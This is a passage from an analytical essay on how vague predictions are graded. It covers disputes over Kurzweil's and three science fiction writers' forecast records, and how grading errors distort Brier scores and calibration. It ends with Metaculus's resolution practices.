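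A prediction's date and place can be just as uncertain. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. Kurzweil himself called 12 predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two, and argued that he had been forecasting by decade. He also graded his prediction that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images as correct by the end of 2009. But he conceded that most US wireless carriers did not offer mobile video calls, and some of his evidence was a phone that Apple introduced in June 2010. Armstrong's volunteers could have counted that phone only because of the two extra years.

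Armstrong told volunteers to assume predictions were about the United States unless Kurzweil had specified otherwise. That doesn't help with the prediction that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare. Kurzweil calls it true based on Afghanistan and Pakistan, but a grader considering all the world's wars could reasonably call it false.

None of the seven instructions covers how to find the facts, such as how long to search or which sources to trust. By Kurzweil's account, no translating telephone was on the market in June 2009, but several were by December. A volunteer relying on memory a few years later could easily get the timing wrong.

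Finally, the grader has to turn all this into a mark. Armstrong's scale had five grades and Kurzweil's had four. Kurzweil didn't count the 17 predictions he called "partially correct" toward his 86%. Half a point for each would have raised his score to 92%.

### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

The 7% that Luu gives Kurzweil comes from grading a different set of predictions, Wikipedia's list, which paraphrases predictions from several books. Luu graded that list because Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in an article that repeated the 86% figure. About 15 of the entries are for 2009 and about 40 are for 2019, a year Kurzweil's review does not cover. Luu set aside several entries as undefined or not worth looking up and judged 4 of the remaining 59 correct. Adding back the three arguable entries and counting them as correct would give 7 of 62, or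 11%.

The lists do overlap. On these seven predictions for 2009, Luu gives a reason for the decision, so it is possible to see where the two graders part:

| Prediction, abridged | Kurzweil | Luu | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct | No | Whether a decline is enough |
| Computers come in sizes from rings and pins to books | Essentially correct | No | Whether every size has to exist |
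| People use computer displays built into eyeglasses | Correct | No | How many users are enough |
| A $1,000 computer can do a trillion calculations per second | Correct | Undefined | Whether anyone can grade it |
| Research has begun on reverse-engineering the brain | Correct | Undefined | Whether anyone can grade it |
| Interest in neural nets and genetic algorithms is increasing | Correct | No | What was happening in 2009 |
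| Researchers have demonstrated autonomous nanomachines | Partially correct | Unknown | Whether to look for the answer |

Kurzweil and Luu would probably have described a desk in 2009 the same way, with a wireless mouse and plenty of cables. Kurzweil points out that he wrote that cables were disappearing, not that they had gone. Luu objects that they had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. Both readings of "are disappearing" are natural, but Kurzweil also wrote, with no "increasingly" to soften it, that mice, microphones, displays and printers would communicate by short-range wireless. He supports this by noting that wireless printers and desktop computers were already common and that the technology was spreading, but wireless devices can be common while most devices still have cables.

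Luu rejects Kurzweil's prediction about computer sizes because it lists rings, pins, credit cards and books, and only the book-sized computer existed. Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays "range from rings and pins and credit cards" up to a thin book. That sounds more like a range of sizes than a list of required items, but a range that starts at rings still needs something about the size of a ring. Kurzweil's examples are a music player not much larger than a credit card, a wrist computer and a jacket with a display in the sleeve. None is about the size of a ring, so Luu has the better case.

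The eyeglasses prediction is harder to judge because its literal reading is also the generous one. If a few soldiers wear such displays, then people use them, and Kurzweil notes that he never predicted they would be common. Luu answers that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so the prediction can't have meant use on that scale. Armstrong's instructions to volunteers would support either grader. He told them not to penalise a prediction for being trivial, which favours Kurzweil, but also that a prediction should let someone who believed it in 1999 do better than someone who didn't, which favours Luu.

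Kurzweil and Luu agree about the arithmetic behind the $1,000 computer prediction. Kurzweil prices a motherboard at $100, a graphics card at up to $600 and everything else at $300, and cites a card with a peak speed of 0.9 trillion operations per second. Luu calls the prediction technically true but doesn't score it, because peak speed is, in Luu's view, such a poor measure that the claim has no definite meaning. Counting it as a success would have raised Luu's score for Kurzweil only from 7% to 8%.

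The only clear dispute about what happened concerns neural nets. Luu dates the surge of interest to 2012, when a program called AlexNet drew attention to the method, and denies that interest was increasing in 2009. Kurzweil replies with a list of products that recognise speech, faces and other patterns. The list shows that engineers were using such methods, but not that interest was growing. Luu gives no figures for 2009 either. A count of research papers by year would largely settle the question.

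As for the nanomachines, Luu did not look them up, on the grounds that one more success would not rescue so low a score.

So in most of these cases, the two graders could agree on every relevant fact and still give different grades. That may not be true of the whole list. An obvious failure needs little explanation, so the predictions with a written reason are probably more open to dispute than the rest.

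Paraphrasing also affects the grades, sometimes in Kurzweil's favor. Wikipedia's list includes the claim that people can talk to their computer to give commands, which Luu accepts. The closest prediction in Kurzweil's own review is much more ambitious, describing spoken-language interfaces as "ubiquitous" and often combined with animated characters, and Kurzweil grades it only "partially correct". Luu is more generous than Kurzweil here, apparently because Wikipedia's paraphrase kept only the easiest part of the prediction.

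The volunteers' grades make it possible to break up the 79-point gap between Kurzweil and Luu, at least roughly:

| Grading | Share accepted | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on his predictions for 2009 | 86% | – |
| Armstrong's first group on the same year, counting "weakly true" | 42% | 44 points |
| Volunteers on the predictions for 2019, counting "weakly true" | 24% | 18 points |
| The same grades, counting only "true" | 12% | 12 points |
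| Luu on Wikipedia's list, mostly for 2019 | 7% | 5 points |

By this route, more than half the gap appears when someone other than Kurzweil grades his predictions for 2009. Another 18 points come from moving to the predictions for 2019, and 12 from refusing partial credit. The remaining 5 points cover every other difference between Luu and the volunteers. This split is approximate because different people did the grading at most steps. With the Youtopia group in the second row, the first drop would be 56 points and the next only 6. Still, Luu's 7% is much less of an outlier than it looks beside Kurzweil's 86%.

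Luu would object to the 12% because it is a share of all the grades, not of the predictions. If each of the 105 statements for 2019 gets the average of its grades, only 3 round to "true", while 32 round to "false". By that count, the volunteers were harsher than Luu. But a few dissenters can pull an average away from "true" even when a large majority chose it, as could happen on the panel that graded *The Year 2000*. Luu also worries that volunteers could skip statements, which would distort the totals. This can't have mattered much for 2019, since the 24 volunteers who finished the list supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 grades.

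### Arb Research's grades for three science fiction writers

Kurzweil's predictions have unusually many rival gradings, but a second case shows the same disagreements among people who had no personal record to defend. The consultancy Arb Research collected predictions from the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, roughly a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and, with help from contractors, scored each prediction as correct, incorrect, or "ambiguous/near-miss".

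Karnofsky leaves the last group out when he calculates accuracy. The table adds two other ways of treating it, for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Accuracy without them | Accuracy if they are misses | Accuracy if they are hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
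| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Luu would drop the ambiguous predictions but count near misses as misses, which would put each writer's accuracy between the first two figures. Heinlein ranks last under every rule, but Asimov and Clarke swap ranks if near misses count as hits.

Luu also disputes many of the individual grades and questions whether some of the passages are predictions at all. One passage that Arb scored as right is a string of questions, including whether the public would lose interest in sport if computers made the results more predictable. Another is the claim that society "may well" make the fullest use of computers' ability to foster creativity. Luu would not grade either, because no outcome could have made them false. If graders mark such passages right whatever happens, including them can only raise a writer's score.

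Other grades depend on what a single phrase means. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people conduct their business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb scored this as correct, and Karnofsky takes "conduct their business" to mean making a business call. If it meant doing a whole job from a beach with no loss of productivity, the grade would be much more doubtful. The year is also open to argument, because Karnofsky lists it as a prediction about 2000, but Clarke wrote "perhaps only fifty years from now", which would be 2014. Most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally gave those the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

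Arb offered to pay for corrections, and one commenter challenged several of its grades for Heinlein's predictions. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would arrive much sooner than in fifty years. Arb marked this incorrect because it took him to mean travel for large numbers of people. The commenter thought any space travel should count, since Heinlein was writing eight years before the first satellite. The person who collected the data for Arb replied that the passage is about an ordinary couple who might retire to the Moon. The commenter looked it up, found the prediction in the middle of a discussion of lunar hospitals for old people, and agreed that this made Arb's reading considerably more plausible. A grader who saw only the extracted sentence could not have known about the surrounding discussion.

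Arb and the commenter also disagreed about Heinlein's prediction that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door, to be paid for on delivery. Arb took this as a forecast of commercial trips that consumers could afford. The commenter took it to mean that the technology would be ready as soon as somebody, perhaps a government, was willing to fund it. Both knew the surrounding text, but neither changed their interpretation.

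The commenter was harsher than Arb about a third prediction, that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net. Arb's data listed this as correct, apparently because autopilots exist. Arb's collector agreed that the grade was wrong and explained that the team had noticed the mistake earlier but had corrected the wrong copy of the data. Arb proposed changing the grade to "ambiguous", while the commenter wanted a complete miss. Some disagreement between published grades therefore comes from clerical error rather than from how people interpret language.

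### Harsher graders and different readings

A harsh grader sets a higher bar than a lenient one on every prediction. If that is the only difference between two graders, the lenient one will accept everything the harsh one accepts, plus some more. If they read particular predictions differently, each will accept some that the other rejects. For true-or-false grades, the two kinds of disagreement add up like this:

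disagreements = gap between their totals + 2 × predictions that only the harsher grader accepts

Suppose one grader accepts 60 out of 100 predictions and another accepts 40. If the second is simply stricter, they disagree on 20. If 10 of the second grader's 40 are predictions that the first rejected, they disagree on 40, although their totals are the same. An organiser can allow for a grader who is always strict, for example by having the same person grade every forecaster, but that won't correct for odd readings of particular sentences.

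Kurzweil and Luu may differ in more than harshness. On the seven predictions in the table, Luu never accepts one that Kurzweil turns down, but Kurzweil accepted all but 20 of his 147 predictions, so there were few on which anyone could have been more generous. Luu was more generous on the prediction about talking to computers, where Wikipedia's wording made that possible.

Luu also switches between judging predictions by their letter and by their spirit. Luu accepts Kurzweil's prediction that people would be able to talk to their computers in 2009 because it was technically true, but adds that it was false to the spirit of Kurzweil's vision. For 2019, Kurzweil predicted that computers able to make their own art and music would emerge in all fields of the arts. Luu grants that this may be technically true but rejects it because it is not close in spirit. Under a single standard, both predictions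 would have received the same grade, a fail if judged by the spirit and probably a pass if judged by the letter.

Kurzweil's grades vary in the same way. In his section on computers, he grades the prediction that most text would come from speech recognition, with keyboards still in use, as "partially correct". In his section on education, he grades nearly the same prediction as "wrong". He may have given the first version some credit for an extra claim about the software's accuracy. But both versions correctly predict that keyboards would still be in use, and he gave the second version no credit for that.

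The dispute over Heinlein is the clearest evidence that differences in harshness don't fully explain the disagreement. One commenter was more generous than Arb about space travel and interplanetary travel, but less generous about the control of aircraft. A grader who was consistently harsher or more lenient than Arb would not produce that pattern. However, three predictions that someone picked out to argue about can't show how common the pattern is, and Luu's published objections to Arb's grades all argue for harsher ones.

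The two kinds of disagreement can't be separated using only the volunteer groups' totals. The best data for separating them are the grades from the 24 people who graded all 105 predictions for 2019. An analyst could subtract each volunteer's average grade from that volunteer's grades and measure how much disagreement remains. If most of it disappeared, the volunteers would differ mainly in harshness. The published summaries give averages by statement, not by volunteer, so they can't be used for this calculation.

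### Self-interest, hindsight and ignorance

None of this explains why a grader prefers one reading to another. The obvious suspicion about Kurzweil is that he favored readings that benefited him. IEEE Spectrum points out that his business ventures, including a nine-day course for executives that cost $15,000, depended on the credibility of his forecasts. At least six of his 147 predictions also concern software or devices that read text aloud. He marks them all correct, and for most of them his evidence includes machines or programs from companies he founded.

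Luu reports a similar case, where a futurist claimed 5 successes out of 10 but most commenters on an internet forum allowed at most one. There was also an exception. Luu scored the 2004 predictions of Steve Yegge, a software engineer, at 4.5 out of 9, but Yegge thought that readers were being too generous and gave himself a lower score. So forecasters with a stake in the result do not always grade themselves leniently, and those who want to learn from their mistakes may have a reason to be strict.

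Self-interest also poorly predicts which of Kurzweil's grades are generous. He built his career partly on speech technology, yet some of his lowest grades are in that field. Besides the "wrong" for dictated text, he gives only "partially correct" to the prediction that synthetic voices would sound fully human, because they still sounded synthetic in longer passages. His knowledge of the subject may have made it harder for him to interpret his predictions loosely.

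Outside graders can have a stake in the result too. Luu's essay argues that famous futurists reasoned badly, and Karnofsky's argues that long-range forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up in favour of his own conclusion. Luu could be suspected of similar bias for not looking up the nanomachine prediction and two others, but even if all three had come true, Luu's score for Kurzweil would have risen only to 11%.

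Hindsight is harder to distinguish from generosity. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and in jewellery such as rings and earrings. He grades this as correct, and his examples include music players that people clip to their sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He argues that portable computers were heavy objects when he wrote the prediction, and that a phone or music player is a personal computer in every sense that matters. That is a fair point about the word "computer", but a device in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing. Someone who knows that phones ended up in pockets can easily take the prediction to include them, but few readers in 1999 would have pictured them from the word "embedded".

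Hindsight can also make a grader too strict. A prediction that came true may look so obvious afterwards that it seems to deserve no credit, so Armstrong told his volunteers to judge only a prediction's accuracy, not its difficulty or usefulness. To keep hindsight from making them too generous, he asked them to imagine reading the prediction in 1999, but they already knew what had happened since. A better test would be to have some readers write down what a prediction means before they learn the outcome, and compare their readings with those of people who know it. This would be difficult for mobile phones, since everyone knows the outcome, but feasible for obscure technologies. Lehner and colleagues took a related precaution by not telling their graders which events the documents had predicted. None of the gradings of Kurzweil or the science fiction writers had a comparable safeguard.

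Kurzweil blames some of his critics' verdicts on ignorance. When one critic rejected his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, he replied that most chips made for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices already had circuits stacked in layers. Many volunteers would not have known that, so ignorance could well have lowered his score on technical predictions. But Kurzweil also cites a forecast that chips made with a newer stacking method would have only 6% of the market by 2015. A grader who knew both facts could still be unsure whether three-dimensional chips were "commonly used".

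To find out how much ignorance of the facts matters, a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's reasons and seeing whether they changed their grades. Volunteers who had missed the facts should move their grades towards his, while those who disagreed about what the words meant would accept his facts and keep their grades. Luu's comments on eyeglasses and the $1,000 computer fit the second pattern, because Luu concedes the narrow factual point both times but still refuses to count the prediction as a success.

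## What grading errors do to a forecaster's score

When two graders disagree about whether an event happened, at least one of them is wrong, provided the question has an answer. The rate of disagreement therefore gives an estimate of each grader's error rate, which can be used to calculate how much grading errors distort a forecaster's score.

### From agreement to accuracy

Lehner and colleagues made this estimate for their own graders, who agreed on 79% of the events on which both gave a verdict. They assumed that every grader has the same probability p of being right about any event, and that graders err independently. Two graders then agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Their rate of agreement, A, is the sum:

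A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.79, the square root is 0.76 and p is 0.88. Each grader is wrong about 12% of the time, but the two disagree 21% of the time because an error by either one can cause a disagreement.

The equation has a second solution, p = 0.12, because two graders who were each wrong 88% of the time would agree as often as two who were each right 88% of the time. Such a high error rate is implausible for experts on Iran, but the rate of agreement alone doesn't rule it out.

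If the assumptions hold, a second grader helps a lot. Both graders are right 77.6% of the time and both are wrong 1.4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time (77.6 / 79). When they disagree, a third grader can break the tie and is right 88% of the time. The majority of three is therefore right 96% of the time (0.776 + 0.21 × 0.88). Calling in the third grader only for disputes gives the same 96% with an average of 2.2 graders per prediction.

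The 98% is an average over both verdicts, and it is too high for "true" verdicts when events are rare. If only 5% of predictions come true, two graders who both say "true" are right 74% of the time. Lehner and colleagues assumed that true and false events were equally common, which was close enough for their documents.

As a check, they also tried accepting only verdicts with an estimated probability of at least 85%, and got exactly the same results as with the majority verdict. This offers little reassurance because, given these probabilities, the two rules could hardly have differed. A lone grader's verdict already has a probability of 88%, and so does a two-to-one verdict, since the two opposing votes cancel out. A threshold of 90% would have rejected both kinds of verdict.

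### Brier scores with some wrong outcomes

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% for an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Let d be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome. With correct grading, the forecast scores d². If graders get a share e of outcomes wrong, the forecast scores d² with probability 1 − e and (1 − d)² with probability e. The average is:

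expected score = (1 − e)d² + e(1 − d)² = d² + e(1 − 2d)

The table applies this to an event that happened, using the error rates for one grader (12%) and for a majority of three (4%).

| Forecast | No errors | 4% errors | 12% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.118 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.106 | 0.138 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 30% | 0.490 | 0.474 | 0.442 |

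With one grader, the forecasts of 90% and 70% score 0.106 and 0.138 instead of 0.01 and 0.09. The gap between them shrinks by 60%, from 0.08 to 0.032. With a majority of three, it shrinks only to 0.064. The gap shrinks because grading errors worsen the scores of good forecasts and improve those of bad ones.

The forecast of 99% fares worst. With 12% errors, it scores worse than the forecast of 90%, though it was closer to the truth. For two forecasts at distances d₁ and d₂ from the truth, the gap in expected scores is (d₂ − d₁)(d₁ + d₂ − 2e), which is zero when the error rate e equals the average of the two distances. Above that rate, the forecast farther from the truth gets the better score. For forecasts of 99% and 95%, the average distance is 0.03, so even the 4% error rate of a majority of three reverses their order.

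More forecasts would not fix this, because the expected scores themselves are reversed. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, explains that when outcomes are observed wrongly, the usual scoring rules reward good forecasts of the observation rather than of the truth. Suppose certain events really happen 90% of the time. With a 12% error rate, graders will record them as happening 80.4% of the time (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12). A forecaster who correctly says 90% will average 0.167, while one who wrongly says 80% will average 0.158, which is the better score.

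The logarithmic score penalizes a confident forecast severely if the grader gets the outcome wrong, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome. If 12% of grades are wrong, the average penalty for an event that happened is 0.46 for a forecast of 70%, 0.37 for 90% and 0.56 for 99%, so the best of the three forecasts gets the worst score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together, since no common measure is free of problems. For vague predictions, a large difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores may be a sign of a few wrong grades.

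Absolute error, the plain distance d, ranks any two forecasts correctly on average, even with grading errors. The errors multiply every gap in absolute error by 1 − 2e, or 0.76 for a single grader. Stastny and Lehner found that a prediction market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the outcomes than those that readers inferred from intelligence reports. If the administrators had a 12% error rate on the 28 fuzzy questions and made no errors on the other 71, the true gap would be about 0.12, so random errors would not overturn the study's conclusion. But absolute error rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 100%.

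### Why calibration can survive

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A calibration curve plots how often events happened against the probability the forecaster gave them. Lehner and colleagues concluded that grading errors had affected their curve "surprisingly little".

They corrected it by working backwards. If graders are right with probability p, the share of events they mark true is p × (true share) + (1 − p) × (1 − true share), and this can be solved for the true share:

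true share = (marked share + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

They did this separately for verdicts from one grader and verdicts that two graders agreed on, then took a weighted average. At the 0.9 level, the graders had marked 41 of 51 events (80.4%) true. The correction raised this to 84.2% but barely changed the curve as a whole.

The correction was small partly because most of the verdicts were more reliable than a single grader's. If every verdict at the 0.9 level had come from one grader, the formula would have raised 80.4% to 90%, and what looked like overconfidence would have become perfect calibration. If two graders had agreed on every verdict, the formula would have given 81.5%. The actual corrected figure, 84.2%, suggests that about a third of the verdicts came from one grader, which puts the overall error rate near 5%.

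Another reason is that calibration is measured over groups of events, and in each group those wrongly marked true partly cancel out those wrongly marked false. With an error rate of e, the share marked true differs from the true share q by e(1 − 2q). At 50%, the errors cancel completely. At 70%, an error rate of 5% lowers the share by 2 points, and at 90% it lowers it by 4. Lehner and colleagues' forecasts were mostly moderate, with 61% of them between 0.7 and 0.9. The errors pull the calibration curve towards 50%, so they make a well-calibrated forecaster look slightly overconfident.

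No such cancelling protects comparisons between forecasters, which depend on how well each one separates the events that happen from those that do not. A standard decomposition, derived in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), makes the difference precise:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To compute the terms, an analyst groups forecasts by their probability. Calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared difference between each group's share and the overall share. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same events. (Statisticians usually call the first two terms "reliability" and "resolution", words that have other meanings here.)

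Grading errors at a rate e multiply discrimination by (1 − 2e)², so a 5% error rate removes 19% of it and a 12% rate removes 42%. For a well-calibrated forecaster, they also raise calibration error from zero to at most e², which is 0.0025 at a 5% error rate and 0.0144 at 12%. When error rates are small, the loss of discrimination is roughly proportional to e, while the damage to calibration depends on e².

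Lehner and colleagues report that their other measures hardly changed either. By this formula, though, a 5% error rate means that the true discrimination was about 0.081, nearly a quarter above the 0.066 they measured. Grading errors would still explain only a little of the difference between their documents and the 580 numeric forecasts by intelligence analysts that they used for comparison. On an adjusted measure of discrimination, the documents scored 0.24 and the numeric forecasts 0.58, and removing the errors would raise the 0.24 to about 0.30. Lehner and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the narrow range of probabilities in the documents.

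Measured calibration holds up only if graders err in both directions. Suppose graders wrongly reject 20% of the events that happened but wrongly accept only 5% of those that did not. If about half the events happened, these harsh graders would also agree 79% of the time, and each would be right 87% of the time, so their agreement rate would not reveal the bias. But they would mark as true only 42.5% of the predictions in a group where half the events happened, and only 72.5% in a group where 90% did. Such a bias is a realistic worry, since the volunteers on Youtopia graded Kurzweil much more harshly than the first group did.

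### Correcting the scores

If the error rate is known, an organiser can remove its average effect from a Brier score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for this. If errors are equally common in both directions, it is:

corrected score = [(1 − e) × score for the recorded outcome − e × score for the opposite outcome] / (1 − 2e)

If a grader is wrong 12% of the time, the corrected score for a 90% forecast is −0.116 when the grader says the event happened and 0.936 when the grader says it did not. For an event that did happen, the average is 0.88 × (−0.116) + 0.12 × 0.936 = 0.01, which is the score the forecast would get without grading errors. Ferro also constructs corrected scores that average to the error-free score.

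The correction also makes scores noisier. A single corrected score can be negative, which is impossible for a Brier score, and the difference between a forecast's two possible scores grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), or about 1.3. The variance due to grading errors grows by a factor of about 1.7. The correction is therefore useful for a forecaster's average over hundreds of questions, but not for deciding who forecast one particular event better. The calibration correction has the same weakness. If two out of two events are marked true and the verdicts are 93% reliable, it estimates that 108% of the events were true, which Lehner and colleagues enter as 100%.

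Liu and Chen show that three people's answers to the same questions are enough to estimate the error rate, even if people wrongly answer "true" and wrongly answer "false" at different rates. The method uses how often one person says "true", how often two both do, and how often all three do. These three figures determine the two error rates and the share of events that happened, as long as the organiser knows whether that share is above or below half. Otherwise, the organiser can't tell mostly accurate people from people who always report the opposite of what they think, because both can produce the same figures. In tests on a forecasting competition, scores computed this way came close to the true average Brier scores.

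### When graders make the same mistakes

All these estimates assume independent errors. Lehner and colleagues say so, and add that many studies combining several people's ratings make the same assumptions without stating them. Their assumption that graders are equally accurate has little effect on the estimates. Two graders who are right 98% and 80% of the time also agree about 79% of the time, and their average accuracy is 89%.

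Whether graders' errors are independent matters far more. Two graders who rely on the same mistaken news report will make the same error, and their agreement will make both look more accurate. If each grader has an error rate of e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ). The table uses this formula to show what 79% agreement implies. The majority column also assumes that all three graders share a single verdict with probability ρ and otherwise grade independently.

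| Correlation of errors | One grader right | Two agreeing graders right | Majority of three right | Effective number out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 98% | 96% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 96% | 94% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 94% | 92% | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 77% | 85% | 83% | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.2 doubles the majority's error rate from 4% to 8%, and nothing in the 79% reveals it.

The last column uses a formula from survey sampling. Averaging the errors of n independent graders divides their variance by n. If the errors are correlated, it divides the variance only by:

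effective number of graders = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten graders with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. Adding more graders cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is five here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a rough estimate of ρ for people. In its data, 100 people labelled each item by deciding how one sentence bears on another, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of items, which implies a ρ between 0.08 and 0.16. The panel of AI judges in the same study had much higher correlations. Graders of vague forecasts may differ from people labelling sentences, especially if they all search the same archives, and the forecasting studies do not publish the figures needed to check.

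The effective number only approximately describes the noise in an average. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that for plain error rates it is exact only if the graders' errors have equal variance, which in practice means the graders are about equally accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority will be right. That also depends on which graders share errors and on which items.

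### Predictions without a right answer

Some predictions are harder to grade than others, and this alone can make the 88% too high. In an extreme case, everyone would grade the clearest 58% of predictions correctly and toss a coin for the other 42%. Two graders would then agree on all of the clear predictions and half of the rest, or 79% in total.

If the unclear predictions have hidden right answers, as Williamson's view of vagueness implies, each grader is right 79% of the time. A majority of three is also right only 79% of the time, because grading an unclear prediction is like tossing a coin, and a majority of coin tosses is no more accurate than one toss. If the unclear predictions have no right answer, graders are right about every prediction that has one, and the probability p has no meaning for the remaining 42%. So 79% agreement is compatible with an accuracy of 88%, 79% or 100%,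 depending on what kind of predictions the graders disagree about.

Adding a fourth grader helps to distinguish these cases, but adding only a third doesn't, because three graders would be unanimous on 68.5% of the predictions in all of them. If every grader has an 88% chance of being right about every prediction, four graders will split evenly on about 7% of predictions. If they guess at random on 42% of the predictions, they will split evenly on about 16%. Many even splits would show that the disagreement is concentrated on certain predictions, but not whether those predictions are indeterminate or just difficult.

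One way to score indeterminate predictions is fractional resolution, which uses the share of graders who said "true" as the outcome instead of forcing a single verdict. If three of four graders say "true", the outcome is 0.75, and a forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 0.75)², or 0.0225. Meteorologists have used a similar idea for uncertain measurements. In *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*, Candille and Talagrand (2008) treat each observation as a probability distribution and show that the Brier score and its decomposition still work.

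The benefit is less luck. Suppose that a share s of all possible graders would call a prediction true, and the organiser picks one of them at random. The expected Brier score of a forecast f is then:

(f − s)² + s(1 − s)

The first term is the score under fractional resolution, and the second is luck, which is the same for every forecaster. Removing the luck leaves the expected gaps between forecasters unchanged but makes them easier to detect. With only a few graders, some luck remains, because the share among three graders can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With n graders, the expected remaining luck is s(1 − s) / n, so ten graders remove 90% of the original luck.

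When a prediction has a right answer, fractional resolution preserves mistakes that a majority vote would have corrected. If an event clearly happened but one of three graders missed it, the outcome becomes 0.67, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.054 instead of 0.01. Fractional resolution suits splits caused by real differences of interpretation and majority voting suits those caused by carelessness or ignorance, but the split alone is not enough to identify the cause. Guerdan and colleagues show that when graders must pick one answer, inferring their considered opinions requires knowing how often they slip and how they choose when several answers seem reasonable. Letting graders mark every reasonable answer removes the need to know how they choose, but not the need to know how often they slip.

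Calibration also becomes harder to interpret. If a forecaster gives 90% to ten predictions, five clearly come true, and graders split evenly on the other five, the average outcome is 75%. The forecaster looks overconfident even though none of the predictions was clearly wrong. Candille and Talagrand found something similar in simulations, where treating observations as probabilities made measured calibration worse than ignoring the errors did.

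The most serious problem with fractional resolution is that a forecaster's best strategy is to predict how graders will vote, and a forecaster who chooses the wording can make that easy. Lehner and colleagues gave no score to the disputed prediction about Turkey and the Kurdish safe haven, for which the readers' average probability was 0.50. Fractional resolution would set the outcome at 0.5 and give the prediction a perfect score of 0. A forecaster could collect such scores by making predictions vague enough to divide any panel and giving each one a probability of 50%. An organiser can prevent this by writing the questions or by giving little weight to predictions on which the graders split, but someone grading forecasts already in print has only the second option.

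## Disputes over questions with written resolution rules

Forecasting websites and betting markets routinely write resolution criteria for their questions and publish both before anyone makes a forecast. This prevents many, but not all, of the disagreements that graders have over loosely worded predictions. In 2026, two of the remaining disputes concerned markets with hundreds of millions of dollars of trading.

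### The clairvoyant test

Decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, check a question by imagining that they hand it to a clairvoyant. The clairvoyant knows every future event but can't read the author's mind. If the clairvoyant could answer without asking what any word means, the question passes. Stratfor's prediction about Iran fails, because someone who had read every page of the settlement would still have to ask what counts as "backing down". (The clairvoyant must not know the hidden boundaries that Williamson believes vague words have, or every question would pass.)

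Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, asks its question writers to apply this test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" as an example that may not pass, since governments now rarely declare war and may call an invasion a "special military operation". The guidelines also suggest replacing the question of whether the US will decline as a world power with several questions that do pass, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

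A question can pass the test and still be impossible to grade, because a grader, unlike a clairvoyant, needs evidence. So the guidelines also tell writers to name an authoritative source and to have a plan in case it stops publishing.

### Questions that Metaculus annuls

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. Two careful forecasters may read the same criteria differently. If both readings are reasonable, resolving the question as "yes" or "no" gives one of them a bad score through no fault of their own. To avoid this, Metaculus can resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict. It can also annul a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. Nobody receives a score in either case.

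Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). This figure probably includes both kinds of closure, since Metaculus used a single label for them until April 2023. In the study by Lehner and colleagues, who kept the original documents' vague wording, 21% of events ended without a verdict. Written criteria probably explain much of the difference, but Metaculus also chooses which questions to publish, and its moderators can reject those that look hard to resolve.

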